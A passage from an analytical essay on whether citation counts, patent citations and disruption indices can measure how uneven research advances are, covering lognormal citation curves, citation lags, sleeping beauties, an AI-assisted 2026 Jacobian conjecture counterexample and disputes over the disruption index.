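Golosovsky defines fitness as a paper's appeal to readers. He estimated it mainly from early citations, since most of these are direct, and used no independent measure of quality. He tested other parts of the model separately, for instance by checking how well a paper's citations in one year predict those in the next. The finding that fitness is similar across physics, economics and mathematics therefore largely reflects similar early citations, and doesn't show that papers have similar merit or that advances are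 equally uneven in these fields.

Golosovsky's explanations have little to do with the size of advances. He suspects that research teams and institutions have a similar hierarchy in every field, and that editors apply similar standards. He estimates that in all three fields, the least appealing paper journals would accept had 14–18% of the average fitness. Both explanations could be true even if one field's best discoveries were much larger than another's.

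Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2014), in *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals*, found a similar regularity among 42 institutions of very different standing, where differences in achievement seem likely. After division by each institution's average, the citations again fell roughly on one lognormal, with σ = 1.29. Papers from a famous university get more citations on average than papers from an obscure one, but citations are spread nearly as unequally among the papers of each.

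### When only rank matters

If a paper's citations depend only on its rank within its field, as Hanson himself suggested they might, it is easy to prove that every field must have the same curve. Let X be the size of an advance, whether in performance, economic value or influence on later work, and let F(x) be the share of advances in its field that are no larger than x. The rank of the advance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is U = F(X). If sizes vary continuously, then for any u between 0 and 1

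P(U ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

In every field, 1% of advances are in the top 1%. If the citations of each paper, divided by the field's average, are some function g(U) that is the same everywhere, their distribution depends only on g. The sizes, which enter through F, have disappeared. To produce the common lognormal, the function would have to be

g(u) = exp(σΦ⁻¹(u) − σ²/2)

Suppose two fields each produce 1,000 advances in a year, averaging 10 citations each. In the first field, every advance improves performance by between 1.00 and 1.10 units. The second field is identical except that its best advance is a thousand times larger.

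| Rank of the advance | Performance gain, first field | Performance gain, second field | Citations in both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1,100 | 222 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 154 |
| 500 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 5 |

The best advance supplies 0.1% of the year's progress in the first field and 51% in the second. Its paper receives about 2% of the citations in both, so nobody could tell from the citations which field had made the larger advance.

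Authors might cite papers partly by rank. Someone who needs a method will usually choose the best one available and cite it, whether it is 1% better than the alternative or a hundred times better. But strict dependence on rank is hard to believe, because a huge advance should attract people into a field and inspire papers that wouldn't otherwise exist, and those papers would cite it. Hanson therefore has some reason to call strict dependence surprising.

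But a milder version does nearly as much damage. Suppose the logarithm of a paper's citations is a weighted average, with four-fifths of the weight on rank and one-fifth on size. Then consider a field in which the true sizes have σ = 2.28, twice the usual width of citations, so that the top 1% of advances account for 48% of progress. Its citations would have a σ of

0.8 × 1.14 + 0.2 × 2.28 ≈ 1.37

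and the top 1% of papers would hold about 17% of them. That is barely above anesthesiology, the most unequal field in the original study. If sizes had the usual σ of 1.14, the citation share would be 12%. A fourfold difference in how much the top advances contribute would shrink to a difference that a growing field can produce by itself.

In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson allowed that lumpiness may vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't measure. This is a significant concession because the more fundamental sense that matters for a sudden leap is performance.

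### What the average and the reference list remove

Lumpiness concerns how the advances within a field compare with one another, and dividing citation counts by the field's average leaves the ratios between those counts unchanged. The division does remove differences in citing habits between fields, which are large. Golosovsky estimates that the average physics paper from 1984 cited 18 other research papers, while the average mathematics paper cited only 3.6. Dividing by the average also removes differences in the general level of progress. If every advance in one field were ten times as valuable as its counterpart in another, and gained ten times the citations, the two fields would look identical after the division.

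Reference lists are a bigger problem, because they limit how far citations can reflect the size of an advance. Every citation is an entry in a reference list, and these lists vary much less in length than papers do in citations. Albarrán and colleagues found that the 16% of articles with the longest lists made 35% of the references, while the most cited 10% of articles received 45% of the citations. However much a paper owes to an earlier one, it adds only one citation to that paper's count, even if the earlier paper made a thousand-fold advance.

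If every paper in a field cites 20 others, no paper can receive more than 5% of the citations made in a year, even if it was responsible for half of the field's progress. The limit is looser in studies that compare only papers published in the same year. If two of every paper's 20 references are to papers from that year, a single paper could in principle receive half of the citations to that year's papers. But once every paper in the field cites it, a larger advance would receive more citations only if it led to more papers being written.

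### Votes for politicians

Candidates' votes in some elections follow a very similar curve, although they don't measure advances. A year before the citation study, Fortunato and Castellano, in *Scaling and universality in proportional elections*, examined five elections in which voters chose a party and then a candidate from its list: three in Italy between 1958 and 1987, one in Poland in 2005 and one in Finland in 2003. When they divided each candidate's votes by the average for the list, the results from all five elections followed the same lognormal curve, with σ² = 1.08. Under this curve, the top 1% of candidates would receive about 10% of the votes, compared with 12% of citations for the top 1% of papers.

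Fortunato and Castellano reproduced the curve with a word-of-mouth model in which candidates don't differ in merit. Each candidate persuades some acquaintances, who try to persuade their own, and some people have far more acquaintances than others. *On the Power-Law Tails of Vote Distributions in Proportional Elections* (2016) mentions a different model, based on contagion, that fits equally well. As with the urn, the shape of the curve doesn't identify its cause.

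A later study, *Universality in voting behavior* (2012), attributes the agreement between countries to their nearly identical voting rules. Scientific fields also have rules in common. In most of them, authors submit papers to journals, pass peer review and list their references. These rules might produce the same citation curve in physics and economics, regardless of the size of the advances in either field.

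Merit may still matter in both cases. Candidates differ in talent, and talent might vary equally in Italy and Finland, but vote counts alone don't show that the best Finnish politicians are exactly as far ahead of their colleagues as the best Italian ones. Hanson's inference about research likewise needs further evidence that citations respond to the size of an advance, and that they respond in the same way in each field.

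### How to tell rank from size

Researchers could get that evidence by studying fields with a clear measure of performance. In some years the best new method performs 1% better than the runner-up, and in others it performs several times better. If citations depend only on rank, the best paper should have about 1.4 times the citations of the second in both kinds of year, as in the example with 1,000 papers. If citations depend on the size of the advance, the ratio should be higher in the years with a large gap. Researchers would need many years of both kinds, because luck can easily change the ratio for any one pair of papers.

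Patents allow another test. Golosovsky notes that citations to US patents follow a lognormal with σ = 1.1, almost the same as for papers. The values in Scherer and Harhoff's datasets imply a larger σ, about 1.2 to 2.8, so citations can have their usual spread even when the underlying values vary more widely. That doesn't yet show whether rank explains the difference, because citations that rose slowly but regularly with value would give the same result.

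Economists could test whether citations respond to economic value or only to rank by comparing technologies. Trajtenberg found that the value of CT scanner patents rose roughly with their citations raised to the power of 1.3. If citations respond to value in the same way everywhere, the exponent should be about the same in other technologies. If they respond only to rank, it should be higher where values are more unequal, from about 1.1 at σ = 1.2 to about 2.5 at σ = 2.8.

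A good first comparison would be between pharmaceuticals, where the French renewal estimates imply a σ of about 1.4, and electronics, where they imply about 2.1. The citation distribution should be about 1.5 times as wide in electronics if size drives citations, and equally wide in both fields if rank does. The stock-market estimates show almost no difference in σ between the two fields, so economists would first have to establish which method is right. Doing so would also supply the evidence Hanson asked for, that some fields really are much lumpier than others.

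## How long citations and patents take to register an advance

Even if citations reflected the size of an advance in every field, they would have to accumulate quickly to give warning of a leap like the one Yudkowsky had in mind, which might take a few years at most. The citation lag, the time between the publication of an advance and the citations that mark it as important, can be longer than that. A historian can wait, but still needs a record that dates the advance correctly.

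### How citations arrive

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modeled when a paper's citations arrive as well as how many it eventually gets. Their model combines fitness and cumulative advantage with aging, because even a famous paper loses its novelty as later work absorbs its ideas. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, write the expected number of new citations per year as

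dc/dt = λ × P(t) × (m + c)

Here c is the number of citations so far, λ is the paper's fitness compared with other papers, and P(t) is the aging factor, which rises after publication and then fades. The constant m gives a new paper some weight before anyone has cited it, like v₀ in the urn. Without it, an uncited paper could never get its first citation, as Guo and Suo (2014) objected in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*. Wang and his co-authors set m to 30, about the number of references in a typical paper.

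Dividing both sides by m + c and adding up over time gives

ln((m + c)/m) = λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/s)

and therefore

c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/s)) − 1)

Φ, the same bell-curve function as before, rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. It reaches one half at e^μ years, and s sets how gradually it rises. Once Φ has reached 1, μ and s no longer matter, and the paper has its final total of m × (e^λ − 1), which differs between papers only because of their fitness, λ. But early citations depend on λ, μ and s, so a slow paper with high fitness can at first look just like a fast paper with low fitness.

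Suppose the fast paper has a fitness of 1 and reaches the halfway point of its aging after three years. The slow paper has a fitness of 3 and reaches that point after seven years. Both have s = 1.

| Years after publication | Citations, fast paper | Citations, slow paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 30 | 61 |
| 10 | 43 | 174 |
| 30 | 51 | 454 |
| Final total | 52 | 573 |

After two years the slow paper is one citation behind the fast one, but it ends up with 11 times as many. The yearly counts don't do much to distinguish the two papers either. The fast paper gains about 4 citations in its first year and 8 in its second, while the slow paper gains 2 and 9, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

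Real papers behave similarly. Wang, Song and Barabási took papers from a leading biology journal, a general science journal and a physics journal that each had five to nine citations after two years. Over the next 18 years, their citation totals diverged. Papers with a fitness of about 1 gained citations at different rates at first in the three journals, but their totals converged, as the model predicts.

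### How well the model predicts

A researcher can forecast a paper's citations by fitting λ, μ and s to its citations from the first few years and extending the curve. Wang, Song and Barabási did this for 4,492 physics papers from the 1960s. For 93.5% of them, the actual count 30 years after publication fell within two standard deviations of the most likely predicted value. Three older models underestimated the counts for more than half of the papers by more than two standard deviations. Wang, Song and Barabási's paper gives the fitting period as five years in one place and ten in another, which makes the 93.5% figure harder to judge.

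When Wang, Mei and Hicks tried to replicate the procedure in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), they got absurd values for 14.75% of papers, including a fitness above 10. A fitness of 10 implies more than 660,000 citations. They got better predictions by simply using a paper's early citations as the estimate of its later total. *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) attributed the problem to overfitting, in which a flexible curve follows the random ups and downs of a few early citations. Shen and colleagues showed that this can be remedied by starting from the range of fitness common among all papers and adjusting it to each paper's own record. With ten years of data, their average error over the following ten years was about 8%.

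That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the total after 20 years includes the citations from the first ten. If a paper has 100 citations after ten years and 110 after fifteen, a forecast of no new citations misses the fifteen-year total by only 9%. Traag points out that even if yearly citations were random, the ten-year total would correlate at 0.71 with the twenty-year total. A fair test would compare forecasts of new citations only.

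The model is least accurate for papers that gain citations slowly, many of which end up among the most cited. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and sorted them into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. After two years, papers in the slowest group, 8% of the sample, had about as many citations as the others, but only 7% of their fifty-year total. About 60% of them ended up in the most cited tenth of the sample, where they made up about half the papers. The model's forecasts for this group, based on ten years of data, were off by about 40% on average.

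Even this probably understates the problem, because the tests reveal little about papers that start with almost no citations. Reia and Fontanari left out the 79% of papers that had fewer than ten citations after five years, and the earlier tests used nearly the same cut-off. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their model can't predict a late revival, such as the burst of citations to old papers on superconductivity after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s.

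### Papers that slept for decades

In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies citation data, used the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that go unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention. He described them by how long they went unnoticed, how few citations they received in that time, and how many they received in the next four years.

How rare sleeping beauties are depends on the citation thresholds used to define them. For *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan searched 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited for five years. Only 52 of them, or one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. With looser criteria, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in 1,000 medical papers with few or no citations in the first five years becomes a sleeping beauty.

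Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell short of the line in each year between:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − yₜ) / max(1, yₜ)

Here yₜ is the number of citations in year t alone and ℓₜ is the height of the line. If a paper's citations climb steadily to 10 a year, B is 0. If it has none until its tenth year and then gets 10, B is 45.

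Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers spanning more than a century. The scores ranged continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties, and the researchers concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. The top 1% of papers scored at least 33. That group would include the paper with 10 citations in its best year, which is hardly a breakthrough. The top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000, scored at least 318.

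A forecaster needs to know how many major advances start slowly. Nearly all papers that are ignored at first stay ignored, but many of the most successful papers can still be slow starters, as they were in Reia and Fontanari's sample.

Some of the delays are extremely long. These four papers are among the 15 with the highest scores.

| Paper | Published | Awoke |
|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 |
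| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 |

The recipe for graphite oxide worked in 1958. Its citations took off half a century later because chemists had become interested in graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon that they can make from graphite oxide. The delay for Pearson's paper is even stranger because statisticians had used his method, principal component analysis, for decades before citations to the paper took off in 2002.

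Thirteen of the top 15 papers awoke between 1994 and 2007, which suggests a cause outside the papers themselves, perhaps rapid growth in the literature or electronic databases that made old papers easier to find. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields, so someone who followed only the original field would have missed most of the awakening.

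Counting citations for longer catches more of these papers but creates other problems because, as Golosovsky found, citation curves diverge as papers age. Lags also change over time. Traag reviews evidence that papers' citations now peak and decline sooner than they used to, mainly because many more papers appear each year. In a fast-growing field, citations to an advance may therefore rise and fall sooner.

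### Why patents appear late

By law, most patent offices keep an application secret until 18 months after its earliest filing date. In the United States, an applicant who doesn't seek protection abroad can ask to keep the application secret until the patent is granted. The US patent office has recently taken a little over two years on average to reach a decision, and the European office often takes longer.

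Citations add a second delay. Suppose a company applies for a patent in January 2026. The application becomes public in July 2027. An engineer at another company reads it, improves on the invention and applies in January 2028. If that application takes 26 months, the new patent and its citations appear in March 2030, more than four years after the first company applied. An examiner may cite the first application earlier, against a similar one already pending, but such a citation doesn't show that anyone learned from the first application. The stock-market method of Kogan and colleagues gives a value within days, but only once the patent office has granted the patent.

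The delays also make recent years look less inventive than they were. If researchers count granted patents by year of application, the last few years always show a drop because many applications are still pending. Researchers usually deal with this by ending the series a few years early, but that removes the period a forecaster cares about most.

Citation counts for recent patents are also too low. To correct for this, researchers can compare each patent only with others from the same year and field, or they can scale up its count, as Hall and colleagues did, based on how citations normally spread over a patent's life. For example, if patents usually receive 20% of their citations in the first four years, the researcher multiplies a four-year-old patent's count by five.

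Scaling up citation counts to correct for a patent's age works for averages over many patents, but not for picking out a single one. If patents eventually average three citations each, they average 0.6 at four years old, so the correction multiplies their counts by five. Even if all the patents were equally good, chance would leave about 55% of them with no citations at that age. Those stay at zero after the correction, while a patent with one citation rises to five. The correction also undervalues any invention that people are slow to appreciate, because it is based on the usual citation schedule.

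### A breakthrough that nobody had to wait for

Within hours, mathematicians recognized one of the best-known results of 2026, which concerned the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, open since 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first, so no two points land in the same place.

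On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on the social network X. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens took the headline of its article, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, from the announcement. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

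2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, 2026) calls this "an extremely quick verification". Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, since far more terms have to cancel than there are coefficients to adjust. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

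Other work followed at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), a computer-checked proof, is dated July 20. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that another mathematician found an infinite family of counterexamples the same day, and that a geometric explanation appeared on July 23. By September 12, Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, had shown how to find a counterexample by hand. An October paper, *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026), called the result a "historic breakthrough".

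Citation counts may never properly reflect an advance. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), for example, cites Alpöge's post on X and several blog posts. A database that counts only citations between papers would miss all of these.

Mathematicians recognized the counterexample quickly because they had agreed for decades that the question was important, and anyone could check the answer. Neither was true of the graphite oxide recipe, whose main use nobody had thought of in 1958. A sudden advance in AI could resemble either case. If it beats a famous record or settles a famous problem, people will know long before the citations arrive, but a training method whose value appears only at a much larger scale could go unnoticed for years. The counterexample's influence on later mathematics is still unknown, and citations may eventually help measure it.

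A historian who knows the usual lag can work back from a rise in citations to estimate when a large group of advances appeared. This fails for a single advance, because the lag can be anything from a few hours to a century. Publication dates are more precise, but a result can also be published after the ability to produce it already existed. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) reports that Anthropic had released the model Fable 5 on June 9. Ramos and colleagues note that the mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question that led to the counterexample. The model could therefore probably have found it at least 40 days earlier if somebody had asked. To find out when AI first became able to do this, researchers would have to ask older models the same question.

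## Whether disruption indices identify breakthroughs better than citation counts

A citation count doesn't show what an advance did to older work, even after decades. Two inventions can be cited equally often even if one makes its predecessors more useful and the other makes them obsolete. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, wanted to distinguish these cases. They were studying patents from universities, which critics feared were serving existing industries instead of opening up new technologies because of their commercial ties. Citation counts couldn't settle the question, because more federal funding and closer commercial ties were both associated with more highly cited patents.

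Funk and Owen-Smith checked whether later patents that cite an invention also cite the earlier patents it built on. If inventors cite the new patent but no longer cite its predecessors, the new invention has probably replaced the earlier ones. By this measure, federal funding was associated with inventions that replaced earlier technology, while commercial ties were associated with inventions that reinforced it.

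Researchers later applied the measure to papers, and it became known as the disruption index:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both the new work and at least one of its references, and nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the new work. If three later works cite only the new work, two cite both it and its references, and one cites only a reference, then D = (3 − 2)/(3 + 2 + 1), or about 0.17. The index runs from −1, when every later work cites both the new work and its references, to 1, when every later work cites only the new work.

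A Columbia University patent on inserting foreign genes into cells received nearly 340 citations by 2010. Only one of the citing patents also cited its predecessors, and 14 other patents cited the predecessors alone, so its disruption score was 0.95. A Monsanto patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's own weedkiller received 150 citations, all from patents that also cited its predecessors, and scored −0.85. However, a Kodak patent on an early digital camera scored only 0.06 after five years, although digital photography largely replaced film. Funk and Owen-Smith suggest that no single patent covered the change.

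### Missing references and the reported decline

In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that both had become less disruptive over the decades. If disruption marks breakthroughs, this decline would suggest that large advances are becoming rarer.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, nⱼ and nₖ are zero, so the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1, but a bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published charts of scores. About 78% of these patents had no recorded references, as did 97% of the papers with a score of 1 in SciSciNet, an open database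 of papers. When Holst and colleagues looked up a random sample of entries with no recorded references, they found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did list references in the original document.

These errors became rarer as databases improved, which lowers the average score. For example, if 10% of papers have no recorded references and so score 1, and the rest average zero, the overall average is 0.10. If better records reduce that share to 2%, the average falls to 0.02 without any change in the research. When Holst and colleagues removed all papers and patents with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also found nearly the same decline after shuffling the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references the same.

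Park and his co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They included a separate term in their statistical model for works without references, and scores still fell over time. But the fall was small compared with the effect of missing references. Papers from 1969 scored about 0.013 lower than those from the start of the series, while an empty reference list raised a paper's score by 0.69.

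Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, also defended the original finding. They pointed out that SciSciNet has about three times as many works without references as the original data, because it mixes journal articles with book chapters and other publications. This can't fully answer Holst and colleagues, who found the same pattern in the original data, although there they had to remove every paper with a score of 1, including any that deserved it.

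Some of the decline in average disruptiveness may be real, but an average reveals little about rare, large advances. Funk and Owen-Smith had already noticed that the average patent was becoming less disruptive while extreme positive scores were becoming more common.

Empty reference lists also make some of the index's successes less impressive. Funk and Owen-Smith's examples include the patents on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, and on the scanning tunneling microscope. Both scored 1, but neither cited earlier patents, so a trivial patent that cited none would have scored 1 too.

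### Older scientists, Iraq and large teams

In 2026 Cui and co-authors reported in *Science* that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as they age. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in every field. Countries with younger scientists tended to have a larger share of disruptive papers. Cui and co-authors argued that the end of mandatory retirement in the United States in 1994 caused American scientists to cite older literature.

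Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, answered that a paper needs only three citations to look disruptive. If two later papers cite it without citing any of its references, and a third cites both it and one of its references, its score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Lin et al. (2025) report an average of only 0.1 for Nobel Prize papers.

Larrègue and Gingras also named the countries that Cui and co-authors had left unlabeled on their graph. Iraq had the largest share of papers with a positive score, 57.5%, followed by Nigeria with 56%. India had 34.3% and China 26.9%. Age can't explain why Iraq and Nigeria scored so much higher than China, because average career age was 5.2 to 5.5 years in all three. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded systems may cite differently, for example by replacing internationally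 known references with local ones. They also found that American and British scientists had been citing older and older literature since long before 1994, with no visible break afterwards.

The example with three citations is less typical than it sounds, because it assumes that no other papers cite any of the paper's references. If 100 other papers cited them, the score would be 1/103, or about 0.01. The national figures would still count the paper as disruptive, because they include every score above zero. The finding about careers is harder to dismiss because it comes from following scientists over time, although their citing habits may change as they age.

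Another dispute concerned team size. A 2019 study had found that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argued that this result came from the length of reference lists. When a paper has more references, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of them too, and so to count toward nⱼ instead of nᵢ. In 47 million papers, the average score turned negative at about 11 references, and larger teams listed more references. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of single authors, the larger teams scored higher.

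They also proposed a new version, 1D, which calculates the index against one reference at a time and averages the results. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that 1D has the opposite bias. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 50, at most 50 later papers can cite both, so the paper's score against that reference is at least (950 − 50)/1,000, or 0.9. A highly cited paper with many rarely cited references therefore gets a high 1D almost automatically. When Lin, Yang and Wu used the original index to compare papers with equally long reference lists, large teams again produced more papers with strongly negative scores.

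### Replacing the most famous predecessor

The 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues offers a more precise account of what the index measures. It splits the formula into two parts:

D = d / (1 + b), where d = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ) and b = nₖ/(nᵢ + nⱼ)

The first part, d, is positive if most authors who cite the paper do not cite its references. The second, b, compares how often the references are cited without the paper with how often the paper is cited. In a typical reference list, the most cited work receives about 40% of all citations to works on the list, so b depends heavily on that work. Lin and colleagues conclude that the index measures how far a paper displaces its most cited reference. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper describing DNA as a double helix scored 0.96. Its most cited reference was a paper by Pauling and Corey that had wrongly proposed three strands.

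If this account is right, a paper's score depends on the fame of its predecessors as well as on the paper itself. The two papers in the table below have the same number of citations, and later authors use them in the same way.

| References of the new paper | Cite only the paper | Cite both | Cite only references | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 800 | 200 | 100 | 0.55 |
| Famous | 800 | 200 | 9,000 | 0.06 |

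It is also doubtful that authors who leave out the older work have abandoned it. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, examined citations that count as disruptive because the citing paper leaves out the cited paper's references. In 74% of cases, the citing paper also left out every other paper that cited the same work. Fang and Evans think these authors are mostly borrowing a self-contained tool. For instance, the paper that introduced the transformer briefly cites a technique called layer normalization as one component of its design. Similarly, a biologist who cites a statistics program but none of the mathematics behind it hasn't replaced that mathematics, and would probably never have cited it.

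### Tests on papers that experts admire

In the 2025 paper, Lin and his co-authors reanalyzed a survey in which 20 scholars from various fields had named papers that disrupted or consolidated earlier work. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21 on the index, and the consolidating ones averaged −0.011. A randomly chosen disruptive paper outscored a randomly chosen consolidating one 83% of the time. This is fair evidence that the index distinguishes disruptive papers from consolidating ones, although the survey was small and the interviewers had given the scholars an example of each kind beforehand. It doesn't show that the index measures the size of an advance, because the scholars could name important papers of both kinds.

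Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated disruption scores for 511 Nobel Prize papers and found that 21% were negative. Compared with ordinary papers, Nobel papers were unusually common at both ends of the scale and rare near zero. A Nobel paper had a higher score than an ordinary paper 78% of the time, or 89% when the researchers ignored the minus signs. The index therefore identifies important papers better without the sign, which indicates whether a paper was disruptive.

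*Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) compared eight versions of the disruption index with plain citation counts, using 10.7 million papers from 1990 to 2020. These included several groups of papers connected with prizes or other honors. The table gives the chance that an honored paper ranks above a randomly chosen other paper, so 50% is no better than guessing.

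| Honored papers | Number | D | 1D | Citation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computing) | 35 | 63.2% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 196 | 30.5% | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Nobel Prize | 63 | 53.2% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 51 | 62.1% | 87.6% | 98.5% |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 247 | 24.8% | 91.1% | 98.7% |

Citation counts did best in every group. The original index was barely better than guessing for Nobel papers, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues used only recent ones, while the 511 papers in the other test covered more than a century. For Lasker papers and *Science* breakthroughs, it was worse than guessing. The 1D version did much better, but perhaps only because highly cited papers get high 1D scores almost automatically. The 1D version also gave review articles, which summarize existing research, higher scores on average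 than original studies.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether combining an index with citation counts would improve the ranking. In most cases it made no difference. Adding D raised the figure for Turing Award papers by about 2.5 percentage points, but there were only 35 of these papers, and they could choose how much weight to give D.

Even citation counts are less useful than the 99.9% figure suggests, because someone using them to search for the next great discovery would still have a very long list to read. The figure for Nobel papers is 99.86% before rounding, so on average 0.14% of the other papers rank above a Nobel paper. That is about 15,000 papers in a collection of this size, compared with about 250,000 for 1D and about 5 million for D.

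### Whether choosing famous cases is circular

Testing D on prize papers isn't strictly circular, because prize committees don't calculate disruption scores, but the test favors citation counts. Famous papers attract citations partly because they are famous, and a committee is unlikely to honor a discovery that nobody has noticed. The better performance of citation counts therefore doesn't prove that they measure the size of an advance. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare the test to expecting a general fitness score for schoolchildren to identify future world champions. They want researchers to assemble papers that experts consider disruptive but that fall short of a Nobel Prize.

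A stricter test would compare prize papers with others that have similar numbers of citations. James (2025), in *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature*, instead matched Nobel papers with others from the same journals and years. In physics, the average disruption score was 0.74 for the Nobel papers and 0.66 for the others, and the gaps in chemistry and medicine were smaller. But missing references affect this comparison too, because several Nobel papers in James's data, including the 1957 theory of superconductivity, have no recorded references and therefore score exactly 1.

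Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, used famous cases to build a new measure. They found 105 patents behind inventions honored by the National Inventors Hall of Fame in the United States. For each patent they considered its citations in the first five years, its disruption score, and its novelty, judged by new combinations of keywords in the text. They converted each of these into a percentile within the patent's industry and looked for the combination that best distinguished the honored patents from a random sample. The best rule was close to taking the lowest of the three:

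score = min(citations, novelty, disruption)

On the new measure, a patent at the 40th percentile for citations, the 90th for novelty and the 95th for disruption scores only 0.40. A high disruption score can't make up for a lack of citations. This is sensible, because 53% of patents with a disruption score of exactly 1 had a single citation and another 23% had two. Only 10,804 of 4.7 million patents scored at least 0.90 on the new measure.

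Ashouri and colleagues used the honored patents to choose this rule, so those patents can't serve as an independent test of it. They also report that high scores predict a patent's long-term citations, but the score already includes early citations, which would help predict later ones on their own. The Hall of Fame honored these inventions an average of about 20 years after the patents, when their success was well known. The measure may therefore be useful for identifying inventions that experts will eventually celebrate, but those aren't always the ones that improved performance most.

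Percentiles also remove any information about size, just as citations would if they depended only on a paper's rank within its field.

### Direction without size

The original index can't measure size for the simpler reason that it depends on the proportions of the three kinds of later papers, not their numbers. In the first example, three later papers cited only the new paper, two cited both it and its references, and one cited only a reference. If the numbers were 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000, the score would still be 0.17, although the paper would have a thousand times as many citations. Funk and Owen-Smith themselves write that the index captures the direction of an invention's effects, "not the magnitude". In their patent data, its correlation with citation counts was only 0.03.

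They also offered a version that multiplies D by the number of citations. But the information about size then comes from the citation count and has all the same problems. A patent with 1,000 citations and a D of 0.02 scores 20, the same as a patent with 20 citations and a D of 1. For highly cited patents, a tiny and possibly accidental difference in D can therefore change the result a lot.

The disruption index is no better than citation counts as a guide to performance. If a new method is 5% better than the old one and everybody switches, later authors may stop citing the old method, which would bring the new method's score close to 1. If a new method is a hundred times better but later authors keep citing the old one for comparison, its score will be negative.

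In 1995 one team created the first Bose–Einstein condensate in a dilute gas, a state in which very cold atoms behave like a single quantum object. Soon afterwards another team made one from sodium atoms that was more than a hundred times larger. Later physicists usually cited the second team's paper together with earlier work, especially the first team's, so the second paper has a disruption score of −0.55, even though it contributed to a Nobel Prize.

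## Whether uneven research produces sudden jumps in performance

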